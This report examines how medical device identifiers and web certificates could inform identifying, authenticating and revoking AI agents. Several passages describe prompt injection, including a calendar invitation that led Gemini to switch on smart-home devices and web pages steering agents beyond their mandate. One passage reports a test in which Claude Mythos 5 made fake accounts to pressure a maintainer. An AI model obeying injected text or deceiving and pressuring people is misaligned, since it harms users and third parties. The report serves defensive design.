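# Identifying, authenticating and revoking AI agents: lessons from medical device identifiers and web certificate authorities

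## What device identifiers, certificates and AI agents are

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools and other services with limited human supervision. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that agents already run transactions and workflows across organisational boundaries. Agents therefore often act inside organisations other than the one that runs them, and those organisations need to know which agent is acting, who is responsible for it and how to stop it.

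Medicine and the web have each dealt with part of this problem. A 2013 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule requires manufacturers to label medical devices with a code called a unique device identifier (UDI). Since the mid-1990s, websites have used signed files called certificates to prove their names to browsers.

### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Security engineers distinguish identification, authentication and authorisation, which people often confuse. Identification establishes which thing something is, authentication proves it, and authorisation determines what it may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats all three as foundations for managing agents.

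Identification needs only an identifier, a string that names one thing. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity adds that nobody ever assigns the same identifier to a second thing within a given context. This definition does not tie the string to whoever presents it. For example, a car's number plate is an identifier, and anyone who has read it can repeat it.

In authentication, a claimant supports its claim to a name by showing that it possesses and controls something that belongs with the name, such as a password or a cryptographic key. A credential is data that lets its holder prove a claim in this way. The relying party is whoever receives the credential and decides whether to accept it.

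Even after an agent logs in successfully, a system must still decide what it is authorised to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for the request it is making. Poor identification leads an investigator to the wrong product, weak authentication lets an impostor in, and bad authorisation lets a genuine agent spend money without permission.

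### Reading a device identifier

FDA (2025), in its list of UDI formats, prints this example:

`(01)51022222233336(11)141231(17)150707(10)A213B1(21)1234`

A scanner uses the numbers in parentheses to identify what kind of data follows. This code uses the format of GS1, one of three organisations that FDA has accredited to issue UDIs.

| Part of the code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (01)51022222233336 | Device identifier: the labeler and the version or model |
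| (11)141231 | Made on 31 December 2014 |
| (17)150707 | Expires on 7 July 2015 |
| (10)A213B1 | Lot A213B1 |
| (21)1234 | Serial number 1234 |

The top row is the device identifier (DI), which is the same for every unit of the model. The other rows form the production identifier (PI), which varies by lot or unit. FDA's *UDI Basics* explains that the "labeler" is whoever puts the label on the device, usually the manufacturer, and that the label must show the code in both plain text and machine-readable form. If hospital staff reprocess and reuse a device, the labeler must also mark the code on the device itself.

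The PI contains a serial number only if the label has one, and FDA does not require any PI for devices in class I, the lowest-risk class. So a UDI may identify a particular pump, a lot of several thousand catheters, or only a model of bandage.

Labelers also file a description of each model in a public database, the Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID). It contains DIs but no PIs. Anyone can look up a DI to find the product and the company behind it, but finding out where unit 1234 went requires the distributor's and the hospital's records.

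The code's only safeguard is a weak one. The last digit of the DI, the 6, is a check digit. Multiplying the thirteen digits before it alternately by 3 and 1, starting with 3, and adding the results gives 64, and the check digit brings the total to 70, a multiple of ten. If a clerk mistypes any single digit, the total is no longer a multiple of ten and the computer rejects the entry. But a forger can calculate a valid check digit, or simply copy a genuine label onto a counterfeit product, and the scanner will read it as normal.

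FDA did not adopt UDIs mainly to stop forgers. For many years medical devices had no industry-wide standard numbers, which made it hard for hospitals to track stock and for researchers to follow how products performed, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Implementing Unique Device Identification*. Congress directed FDA to set up a system. In the final rule, FDA's *Unique Device Identification System* (2013), the agency gave several reasons:

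- Staff could confuse similar devices and use the wrong one.
- Reports of injuries and malfunctions often left it uncertain which device was involved.
- Slow identification during a recall left faulty devices in use on patients.

FDA phased in the requirements over seven years. It estimated that they would cost domestic labelers about $86 million a year but did not estimate the benefits in dollars. FDA acknowledges in *Benefits of a UDI System* that the system will deliver its full benefits only if hospitals and others record and use the codes.

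### Keys, certificates and chains

Websites use a pair of keys to prove their names, because an impostor could easily copy a printed code. The keys are two very large, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature over some data, and anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the data since. Working out the private key from the public key would take an infeasible amount of computing.

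A public key is just a number, so a browser connecting to a bank cannot tell from the key alone whether it belongs to the bank or to an eavesdropper intercepting the connection. The browser can check this with a certificate, a signed statement that binds a public key to a name, such as a domain name, for a limited time. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that first checks that the applicant controls the name, signs the certificate.

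But now the browser has to trust the CA's key, which is the same problem one level up. The answer is a chain of certificates that ends at a key the browser already has. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues certificates free of charge, publishes its chains. In one of them an intermediate CA named YR1 signs the website's certificate, Root YR signs the certificate of YR1, and an older root, ISRG Root X1, signs a certificate for Root YR. A browser that meets this chain works through it roughly as follows:

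1. It compares the domain name in the website's certificate with the address the user asked for, and checks the dates.
2. It checks the signature on the website's certificate with the public key of YR1.
3. It checks the certificate of YR1 with the public key of Root YR.
4. It checks the certificate of Root YR with the public key of ISRG Root X1, which the browser's maker has already built in.
5. It checks a fresh signature that the website's server makes with its own private key during this connection.

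Most chains have only one intermediate. This one has an extra link because Let's Encrypt generated Root YR only in September 2025 and browsers do not yet include it. NIST calls the built-in key at the end of the chain a trust anchor. Software trusts this key because someone installed it, without needing another signature. Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and does the daily signing with intermediates, which are much easier to replace than a key built into millions of browsers. The server sends its intermediates with its own certificate so the browser does not have to find them.

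The fifth step matters most for the comparison with UDIs. Anyone can download a bank's certificate and present it, but they can't use it to impersonate the bank without the private key.

A certificate proves only that its holder controls a domain, though some certificates also name an organisation. It does not show that the shop at that address is honest or that its software works. CAs can also sign for the wrong party, as happened in 2011 when intruders at the Dutch CA DigiNotar issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Certificates expire after a maximum lifetime that was 60 months in 2012 and is 200 days in 2026. It will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029, according to Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*.

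### Why agents need both

A UDI remains useful for years. If a surgeon's team records the code of a hip implant, the hospital can find that patient ten years later when the manufacturer recalls the model. But the code has no protection against copying. A certificate is hard to forge, but it is of little use to an investigator afterwards because it has probably expired and never identified the version of the software behind the website.

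Agents need a name that outlasts any one credential, so that order records, incident reports and recalls can refer to them. They also need a credential that an impostor cannot copy from a log file. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for AI systems that draw on both traditions, citing the serial numbers used in product recalls, the tail numbers that link aircraft to their maintenance histories, and website certificates. Surapani and colleagues, working from a security perspective, reach much the same combination. The strongest pattern they find pairs a stable identity record with narrow, short-lived authority.

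### A purchasing agent at the distributor's door

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to restock its supplies. A software vendor operates the agent, which runs on another company's model. When catheters run low, the agent sends an order to a medical distributor.

The hospital group is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The software vendor is the operator, because it deploys and runs the agent. The distributor is the relying party. The model's developer has no dealings with the distributor, but an update to its model could change how the agent places orders.

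The distributor sees a request for 4,000 catheters with a name attached. The name is weak evidence of who sent the request because, as Chan and colleagues note, any attacker can put the same string in a request. Often the request will also carry an API key, a long secret string that gives access to a service. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argued that such keys do not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains one can use it. Yet Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

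Before it ships anything, the distributor would like to know:

- whether the order really comes from the vendor's agent;
- whether the hospital group gave that agent authority to buy, and for which goods and up to what sum;
- which version of the agent, and which running copy, placed the order;
- whom to call if the orders go wrong, and how to block this agent without cutting off the hospitals.

A device label would help identify the version, and a certificate would help confirm the vendor's name, but neither would show the hospital group's permission. Surapani and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which a service may trust the platform that sends a request but be unable to identify the human behind it.

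Official guidance does not yet cover the distributor. Booth and colleagues limited NIST's first effort to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control them, and left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The project was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), published by NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE.

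### How agents differ from devices and servers

An agent is software, so unlike a catheter, it can be duplicated. Anyone with the files and the keys can run a second copy that is cryptographically identical to the first. The same is true of servers, and large websites run on thousands of machines under one name, but this is rarely a problem because visitors do not care which machine answers. The particular copy matters more with agents because each running copy, or instance, has its own task, history and credentials. Chan and colleagues observe that instances of the same system can behave differently because of a user's instructions, a malfunction or a hijacking by an attacker. For example, the distributor may receive a hundred good orders and one bad one from instances of the purchasing agent that all run the same code.

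Unlike catheters, agents can also start other agents. The purchasing agent might hand price comparison to one sub-agent and the order to another. Some context can be lost at each handover. Surapani and colleagues describe how a sub-agent can call a service with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the person who asked for the work.

A manufacturer that brings out a new version or model of a device gives it a new DI. By contrast, the vendor can change the purchasing agent in an afternoon by editing its prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, and the model's developer can change the agent by releasing an update. Adding a tool can also change what an agent does. If the vendor approved an agent to read a calendar and the agent later gains access to payments, it can do more even though nobody has deployed new code.

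Lifetimes differ just as much. An implant may stay in a patient for decades and a website may last longer, but a sub-agent may exist only for the few minutes it takes to place an order, so even a 47-day certificate would far outlast it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative from SPIFFE, an open framework for giving running software its own identity. An agent proves to an identity service what it is and receives a credential that is valid for minutes and carries a name such as spiffe://corp/agents/procurement. The name can stay the same each time the credential is replaced. But this name identifies a role, so if every copy of the purchasing agent uses it, the distributor still cannot tell which copy sent the bad order.

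The hardest difference to handle is that an agent's behaviour is less predictable than an ordinary program's. An ordinary program that logs in to a supplier's system runs the same steps each time, so a supplier that knows the program knows roughly what to expect. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, partly from text its developer never saw, and the same input can produce different actions on different runs. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent with a valid credential can therefore act outside its mandate immediately after authentication, for instance because it has just read a web page containing hostile instructions. The distributor could successfully verify every signature on the order for 4,000 catheters even if nobody at the hospital wanted it.

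## Deciding what an agent's identifier names

The distributor that received the order for 4,000 catheters has to record who sent it. It could record the AI model behind the order, the vendor's purchasing agent, the running copy that placed the order, or just the vendor. If one copy has read a hostile web page, the vendor's name is not enough to find that copy among hundreds. But a record of one copy does not identify the others, which also need to be found if the fault lies in a prompt they all share.

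Device regulators had to choose between naming a product and naming a unit, and they put both into one code.

### When a changed device needs a new identifier

In the US, a device identifier (DI) identifies one version or model of a device. The current federal rules, in eCFR's *Unique Device Identification*, define a version or model as all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition are within limits the labeler sets. If a change results in a new version or model, the labeler must assign it a new DI. The labeler may never reuse a discontinued product's DI for a different product, but can use it again if the same product returns unchanged.

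FDA originally proposed a stricter rule and received about 56 comments. Most were objections that manufacturers would need new DIs for minor changes. Some commenters pointed out that companies use "version" and "model" differently. FDA agreed that its wording was too broad and left the decision to the labeler. It gave the same answer to software makers who worried about frequent updates, saying that an update needs a new DI only if it results in a new version or model. Labelers still cannot change 12 entries in FDA's database without assigning a new DI, according to *The Medical Device Validation Handbook* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

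European law gives software makers more direction. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires a new DI for any change that could lead people to misidentify a device or lose track of it. For software, this includes changes to its original performance, safety or intended use, or to how it interprets data. The regulation gives modified algorithms as an example. Bug fixes and security patches need only a new production identifier (PI).

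*Managing UDI Triggers*, from Australia's regulator, the TGA, gives worked examples. If a manufacturer updates a heart-rate monitor so that it can also diagnose arrhythmias, the monitor needs a new DI. A box of anaesthetic needles also needs a new DI if its brand name changes, even if the needles themselves are the same. The database record for the renamed needles can list the old DI as the predecessor of the new one.

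With so many triggers, a software product may go through several DIs, so Europe has a higher-level identifier, the "Basic UDI-DI". It connects software with the same intended purpose, risk class and essential design, according to *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), guidance from the MDCG, a committee of the EU's member states.

The production identifier (PI) narrows the search within a model. One commenter suggested to FDA that the marking on reusable devices include only one of the PI's items. FDA replied that if a recall covers one lot and the device shows only an expiry date that several lots share, nobody can pick out the recalled devices. For software that users download, the labeling rules in eCFR require the PI to contain the version number.

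FDA exempted class I devices, which are low-risk, from the PI because it wanted to avoid imposing a significant burden and thought precise identification was less urgent for them. Some commenters wanted PIs on electrically powered devices and surgical instruments in this class, but FDA refused. For higher-risk devices, the European Union requires a serial number for every active implant, such as a pacemaker, while other implants may carry either a serial number or a lot number.

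### Giving an ID to each running copy

Chan and colleagues define an ID as an identifier plus attributes, meaning any information that could help someone deal with the AI system. They assign the ID to an instance, which they define by a user and a context window (the text the model is currently working from). In practice, an instance is roughly one chat session.

The identifier they consider has the form `system:instance`. Every instance of a system shares the first part, which changes if the underlying model changes or if somebody fine-tunes it, meaning trains it further on new data. The second part is unique to the instance. For attributes, they tentatively suggest:

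- a system card, which is a document describing the system and its test results;
- a database of incidents involving the system;
- the IDs of any instances that started this one, or that it started.

They would also give each branch its own ID, linked to the common ancestor, when a user asks for a second answer to the same question and continues both conversations. A saved session that a user reopens would keep its old ID, because earlier incidents may still help explain how the instance behaves.

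An operator has little reason to do this unless others ask for it. Chan and colleagues think governments could require IDs for large financial transactions, and online services could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may send. Their precedent is website certificates, which browsers pushed sites to adopt by warning users about sites without them. But for now they recommend only limited experiments in which agents without IDs can still get access.

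Chan and colleagues use hypothetical scenarios to argue for IDs, and they are modest about the gains. In one scenario, an agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls, and the police follow the linked IDs back to the user. They concede that the police could probably have found the user by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly. They also list ways around the scheme. A user can avoid the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session, or can lend an ID to someone else. People who run agents on their own machines have no company to assign IDs. Services that rely heavily on IDs may also accuse innocent users if attackers can fake those IDs.

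### Software or one copy of it

Chan and colleagues' two parts leave out some of what people mean by an agent's identity. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of identity | What it refers to | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and their origin | The model that another company developed |
| Agent | A configured deployment, with its prompt, persona and tools | The vendor's purchasing agent as set up for restocking |
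| Workload | One running process or container | The copy that placed this order |
| Delegated | Authority from a person or organisation | The hospital group's permission to buy |

Each of the first three has a limitation. Two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity even if they behave differently. An attacker can take over the configured agent by inserting instructions into its prompt, without changing the model. Workload identity shows that a trusted process sent the request, but not what the process will do next.

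Otsuka and colleagues do not put delegated identity on the same level as the other three, because a model, an agent or a workload can each be given authority. This is a good reason to keep the hospital group's permission out of the agent's identifier. The same agent might buy for three hospital groups, each with a different spending limit.

Engineers who write internet standards have encountered the difference between an agent and a workload in OAuth, a widely used protocol that gives one program limited access to another service. A program registers with OAuth once and receives a client identifier. In November 2026, two working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) discussed the assumptions behind this identifier at a joint session in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that the field has not always been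 precise about whether it means a piece of software or one instance of it.

This was a smaller problem when an application's copies all did much the same thing. But McGuinness (2026) describes agent platforms that register one client identifier and run many agents under it at once, perhaps one for each user or task. The services these agents contact receive only the platform's identifier. If one agent misbehaves, a service with no other way to tell the agents apart must either keep accepting its requests or block all of them.

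One answer is to keep the client identifier for the software and add a second identifier for each running copy. *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* (McGuinness) argues for this approach, and *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) turns it into a draft specification. The draft builds on *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion*, which proposes a signed statement identifying one running copy. Neither the profile nor the assertion proposal is a standard. The profile is an individual's submission, and the IETF lists the assertion proposal as no longer active.

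The alternative is to register each copy as its own client, so that a service could tell the copies apart without any new field. However, even a sub-agent that runs for three minutes would need its own registration, and its number would not show which software it was running. This is a serious drawback for recalls, because whoever discovers a fault in the software needs to find every copy.

Flanagan reports no decision from the session, and she doubts that one answer suits every purpose. Deciding who is liable for a bad purchase requires different information than deciding whether to allow a request, and some services may not need to identify the agent at all.

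The word "instance" has no settled definition. Chan and colleagues count a chat session as an instance. McGuinness uses the word for running software, such as a container or an installed copy of an app, and says that a user session is not an instance. The two definitions differ on whether an agent is still the same instance after an operator clears its memory.

### What should survive a change

The table below compares four things the identifier could name. Here, "model" means the weights, "configured agent" means the prompt, persona and tools, and "running copy" means a process on a server. "New" marks a change that would produce a new identifier.

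| Change | Model | Configured agent | Running copy | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, loaded without a restart | Same | New | Same | Same |
| Upgrade of a model hosted elsewhere | New | Same | Same | Same |
| Second copy of an instance | Same | Same | New | Same |
| Sub-agent with its own prompt, on the same model | Same | New | New | Same |
| Memory wiped without a restart | Same | Same | Same | Same |
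| Sale to an operator that moves it to new servers | Same | Same | New | New |

The distributor could not learn of every change from any single column, and none of the columns shows that the memory was wiped. A designer therefore has to decide, for each change, which part of the identity should stay the same.

After a prompt edit, the agent should keep its name, because the distributor will want its order history in one place. The vendor should still record a new revision, so that an investigator can find out which prompt produced which order. A larger edit can amount to a new product. If the vendor rewrites the prompt so that the agent also negotiates prices, its intended use has changed, much as it did for the Australian heart-rate monitor. The European test is hard to apply to edits between these two cases, because changing a few words in a prompt can alter an agent's performance in ways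 the vendor does not foresee. Read strictly, the test would require a new DI for almost every edit, which is the burden that device makers complained about to FDA. If the vendor numbers every edit as a revision, investigators can at least trace the orders when the vendor misjudges whether an edit needed a new DI.

An agent should get a new product-level identifier when its model is upgraded. The European Union treats a modified algorithm this way, and Chan and colleagues would change the system part of the ID. If the distributor tested the purchasing agent on the old model, the results may not hold for the new one. The new identifier should point back to the old one, as with the renamed needles, so that past complaints are still easy to find.

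Copying is simpler in principle. If the vendor starts ten copies of an agent, they share a product identity and each gets its own number. But this only distinguishes copies the vendor started. A thief who duplicates a running agent also duplicates its number. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness without binding each copy to particular hardware.

A sub-agent needs its own number and a link to the agent that started it. It may also need its own product identity, depending on what it is. The European Union has a comparable rule for CT scanners and other systems that manufacturers assemble from parts: the whole system has a UDI, and so does each component that is a device and is sold separately. Likewise, if the purchasing agent hands price comparison to another company's agent, that agent should keep the identifier its maker gave it.

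When an operator wipes an agent's memory, the product stays the same but the history that shaped that copy's behaviour is gone. Chan and colleagues keep the old ID for a reopened session because its history still matters. By the same reasoning, a wiped copy should get a new ID. The new ID should link to the old one, because otherwise an operator could escape an agent's bad record by wiping its memory.

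If the vendor sells the agent to another operator, the product identity should change even if the software does not, because the identifier has to lead to whoever is now responsible. Under US device law, a company that relabels a product must assign it a new DI and keep a record of how the new DI relates to the old one. A distributor that only adds its name and contact details does not count as a labeler. Similarly, a reseller that passes on the vendor's agent unchanged could reasonably keep the vendor's identifier.

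### A fresh identity for each task

Security engineer Ryan Hurst, who has worked in the field since the 1990s, argues in Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* that an agent should get a new identity for every mission and lose it when the mission ends.

Hurst's main worry is agents' memory. Researchers at Tel Aviv University hid instructions in a calendar invitation, and the instructions stayed in the memory of Google's Gemini assistant after it summarised the user's schedule. When the user later said "thank you" in an unrelated conversation, the assistant switched on smart-home devices. An agent that also keeps its permissions from one task to the next gives such an attack more permissions to exploit. Under Hurst's scheme, a central service, which he calls an orchestrator, would check the agent and issue it an identity limited to one task. In his example, the identity lasts 30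 minutes and lets the agent sign documents and read a calendar.

Such short-lived identities make accountability harder, though. If the purchasing agent sends the distributor one bad order a week for three weeks, each under an unrelated identity, the distributor has no reason to suspect a pattern. Blocking one of those identities doesn't help because the agent gets a new one for its next task. Chan and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which several services report the same ID to the company that runs the agent, giving the company grounds to investigate and perhaps shut the agent down. Recalls require orders to be traceable for even longer. If the vendor discovers in March that a prompt was faulty in January, it has to find the orders from January.

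Hurst's own sample identifier goes some way towards settling this:

`disc-id://company.com/user/alice/agent/{session_id}`

Only the session ID at the end is new each time, so a service could use the company and user to group Alice's sessions together, though this would reduce her privacy somewhat. Hurst's argument is much stronger for permissions than for names, because permissions can expire with the task without any loss to an investigator.

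It is still unclear whether two tasks by the same agent should share an instance number. If the agent's memory carries over between tasks, somebody needs to be able to connect them. In the calendar attack, the instructions arrived in one conversation and took effect in another, and an investigator with two unrelated session IDs could easily miss the connection. Hurst wants operators to isolate memory between sessions, which would leave less to connect. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that services could track a long-lived ID much as advertisers use cookies to track a browser. A sensible compromise is to give each task a new number and have the operator keep a list linking them, which an investigator could request but an advertiser could not see.

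### A two-level identifier for the purchasing agent

Device labels suggest how to put these choices together: a first part for the product and a second part for the particular copy. In an invented format that follows the layout of a UDI, the purchasing agent's identifier might be:

`(agent)restock.vendor.example/4(rev)17(start)20261204T0915Z(run)7f3a91c2`

| Part of the identifier | Meaning | When it changes |
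|---|---|---|
| (agent)restock.vendor.example/4 | The vendor, the agent and its fourth release | New model, purpose, tools or operator |
| (rev)17 | Seventeenth revision of the prompt and settings | Every edit |
| (start)20261204T0915Z | Started on 4 December 2026 at 09:15 UTC | Every new copy or task |
| (run)7f3a91c2 | This copy, on this task | Every new copy or task, or a memory wipe |

The first row corresponds to the DI and the others to the PI. Without its release number, `restock.vendor.example` serves the same purpose as Europe's Basic UDI-DI, linking the product's history across releases.

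A public registry would need only one entry per release, giving the vendor's contact details, the underlying model, the agent's tools and purpose, and the previous release. The vendor would keep the records of individual runs. Similarly, FDA's database lists each DI but shows only which kinds of PI appear on the label (RAPS, 2024). Each order would include the agent's identifier, because the distributor never sees the agent's screen. Europe already requires medical software without a user interface to be able to transmit its UDI to other programs.

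Suppose the distributor finds a bad order. It first looks up the other orders from run 7f3a91c2. If only that run is affected, the cause is probably something that copy encountered, such as a hostile web page. If the bad orders come from many runs but all carry revision 17, the vendor should look at its latest prompt edit, and the distributor can refuse revision 17 while still accepting revision 16. A manufacturer can likewise recall one lot of catheters without recalling the others.

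The amount of detail could depend on the risk, as it does for devices. An agent that only reads the distributor's catalogue might send just the first part, like a class I device, while one that spends money would send all four parts. Each extra field adds to the vendor's record-keeping, but software can generate the numbers automatically, so the burden should be lighter than it was for bandage makers.

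One weakness of the scheme, shared with the US device rule, is that the vendor decides what counts as a new release. A vendor could switch to a cheaper model and leave the release number at 4. The vendor might also be unaware of a change, because the purchasing agent runs on another company's model. If that company updates the model without notice, both the release and the revision will be out of date. Documentation can also lag. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the model's system card. The vendor can reduce the risk of unnoticed changes by contracting for a fixed, dated version of the model and naming that version in the registry.

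Like a device label, the longer string does not prove who sent it unless the vendor derives the run number from a cryptographic key that only the genuine copy holds.

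## Choosing who issues credentials and what they check

If the vendor derives the run number from a key, the distributor can confirm that the holder of that key signed the order, but not that the holder is the vendor. Anyone can generate a key pair and label it `restock.vendor.example`, so the distributor needs somebody it trusts to check who holds the key.

An account does not reliably show who is behind it unless someone has checked. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

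In a "Sybil attack", one party creates many identities to deceive or outvote others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that anonymous agents would make such attacks possible. An issuer can prevent them only by checking something hard to obtain in bulk.

### Device makers describe their own products

FDA has accredited three agencies to issue device identifiers: GS1, the Health Industry Business Communications Council (HIBCC), and ICCBBA, which specialises in blood, cells and tissue. Under US rules, each agency must offer its numbering system to all labelers on fair and consistent terms, guard against conflicts of interest with them, and send FDA a yearly list of the labelers that use its system.

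The issuing agencies for medical device identifiers mainly make sure that two companies never use the same number. They do not inspect the devices or check that each label is on the right box.

Labelers write their own entries in GUDID. Software can reject an entry with a missing field, but it cannot check whether a glove contains latex. If FDA notices that an entry looks wrong, it can ask the labeler about it, and the labeler has 30 days to correct or explain the entry. FDA can also correct or delete the entry.

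This arrangement depends more on FDA's power over labelers than on any initial check. Device manufacturers have to register with FDA, so it can find them, and most have little to gain from misdescribing a product. An agent registry that copied GUDID would also rely on entries vendors write themselves, but without a regulator to hold them to account. If a vendor's entry lists only a catalogue-reading tool but the agent can also make payments, somebody needs the power to make the vendor correct the entry.

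### Three levels of checking for websites

CAs offer three levels of checking. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, sets the minimum for each.

| Level | What the CA checks | What the certificate names |
|---|---|---|
| Domain validation | The applicant controls the domain | The domain |
| Organisation validation | The organisation also exists, at the stated address | The domain and the organisation |
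| Extended validation (EV) | The organisation's legal registration, its physical presence and the applicant's authority to act for it | The domain, the organisation, its registration number and where it registered |

Let's Encrypt offers only domain validation, and no person takes part in it. If the vendor wanted a certificate for its agent's address, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. A program on the vendor's server generates an account key and registers it with Let's Encrypt.
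2. The program asks for a certificate for `restock.vendor.example`.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string.
4. The program puts the string, together with a fingerprint of its account key, in a file at a fixed address on that website. It can also use the domain's DNS records, the public directory entries that direct traffic to the site.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file from several points on the internet, because an attacker might have hijacked the route from one of them.
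6. The program generates a second key pair for the website and sends the public key in a request that it signs with the private key.
7. Let's Encrypt signs the certificate, and the program installs it. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires.

Passing domain validation proves that the vendor controlled the address for a few moments. A thief who breaks into the web server can pass the same test, and so can a fraudster who buys a misleading domain name. But domain validation costs the CA almost nothing per certificate, which is why Let's Encrypt can issue certificates for free.

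For the two higher levels, staff at the CA consult company registers and contact the organisation. CAs charge for this work.

### A second company called Stripe

Certificate authorities introduced Extended Validation certificates in 2007. One stated aim was to protect users from phishing, according to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019). Browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address, often in green, so that customers could see whose site it was.

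In 2017 Ian Carroll, a security researcher, incorporated a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the payment processor, which is a Delaware company. Carroll paid $100 to incorporate and $77 for an EV certificate (Willison, *12th December 2017*, 2017). The process took less than an hour of Carroll's time, according to a passage quoted in Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). Apple's Safari browser then hid the address of Carroll's site, `stripe.ian.sh`, and displayed only "Stripe, Inc". Carroll pointed out that an attacker would not need a convincing domain name.

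Nobody had broken a rule, since the company existed, Carroll controlled the domain, and the CA, Comodo, had checked both. The weakness, Helme explains in *The power to revoke lies with the CA*, is that legally registered company names need not be unique worldwide.

Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018. Its senior managers took up the case after Carroll complained on social media, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (Comodo CA was later renamed Sectigo). A month later, Hardeman (2018) reported with dismay on Mozilla's security policy mailing list that another CA had issued a certificate to the Kentucky company. Ryan Sleevi replied that this certificate fully complied with the EV guidelines.

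CAs had a reasonable defence of EV. The PKI Consortium (2019), an industry body, gave the example of Bank of America, whose certificate contained its Delaware registration number, 2927442, and a confirmed business location in Chicago. These details identify one company and give customers and the police a starting point for tracing it if something goes wrong. Registration details would also have distinguished the two Stripes, which have different numbers in different states. But browsers did not show the number in their main display, and few customers would have recognised it.

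Apple reduced Safari's EV display in 2018. Chrome and Firefox followed in September and October 2019, moving the company name into a panel that users have to open. Developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explained that the display could protect people only if they stopped entering passwords when it was missing. Research suggested that people did not, though the developers acknowledged that no single study settled the matter. They also thought the display could show confusing company names. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* quotes Johann Hofmann, a Firefox engineer, who also doubted that users notice a missing indicator.

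The case against EV is weaker when software does the checking. The distributor's ordering system can compare a registration number with its customer records every time, whereas a person may overlook a missing badge. The system would still confuse the two Stripes if it compared only names, and so might an AI agent that reads the certificate as text. An agent's credential should therefore include the organisation's registration number and name the register that issued it.

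### What goes wrong at certificate authorities

Carroll's certificate passed every check, but in other cases CAs did not check properly or ignored the rules. Serrano, Hadan and Camp reviewed more than 1,300 reports for *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)* and identified 379 incidents, 348 of them from Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. One incident dates from 2001 and the rest from 2008 to early 2019.

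The most common incidents, 146 of the 379, involved certificates with fields that did not follow the rules. The table shows the main causes of all incidents.

| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 91 | 24% |
| The CA misunderstood a rule or did not know it | 69 | 18% |
| The CA's business decisions, or testing | 52 | 14% |
| Human error | 37 | 10% |
| Faulty internal procedures | 29 | 8% |
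| Inadequate checks on the applicant | 24 | 6% |
| Weak security at the CA | 15 | 4% |

Inadequate checks caused few of the incidents overall, but many of the serious ones. They were behind seven of the twelve incidents that involved what the study calls rogue certificates. Some CAs, for example, accepted a reply from an address such as `ssladmin@` or `info@` as proof that the applicant controlled the domain. If a webmail provider forgets to reserve those addresses, any customer can open one and request a certificate for the provider's domain.

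The 52 incidents in the third row are the most worrying for anyone designing a new scheme. Serrano and colleagues describe the category as mostly cases in which the CA knew the rule but put its own business first. Some CAs backdated certificates to avoid a ban on SHA-1, an outdated algorithm, and others charged customers to revoke certificates whose keys were no longer safe. Applicants pay the CA, but a poor check harms website visitors. A company that charges vendors for each agent it vets would have the same incentive.

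The study is less useful for ranking CAs. DigiCert had the most incidents, with 60, but it was also one of the largest CAs and had reported 22 of the incidents itself. Only 18 of the 77 root CAs and auditors had ever reported an incident of their own. A CA that didn't report its incidents could therefore look better than one that did, and no count can include wrongly issued certificates that went unnoticed.

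In a later study, Camp and five other researchers collected 597 Bugzilla reports covering incidents up to December 2021. Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025), in *PKI Incident Reporting Trends*, argue that better issuance will matter more as embedded devices leave fewer chances to warn users. The same applies to agents that trade with each other, because no person is watching for a warning. Browser makers can go further than a warning and stop trusting a CA altogether, but agents have no equivalent of the browser makers yet.

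### Five proposals for vetting agents

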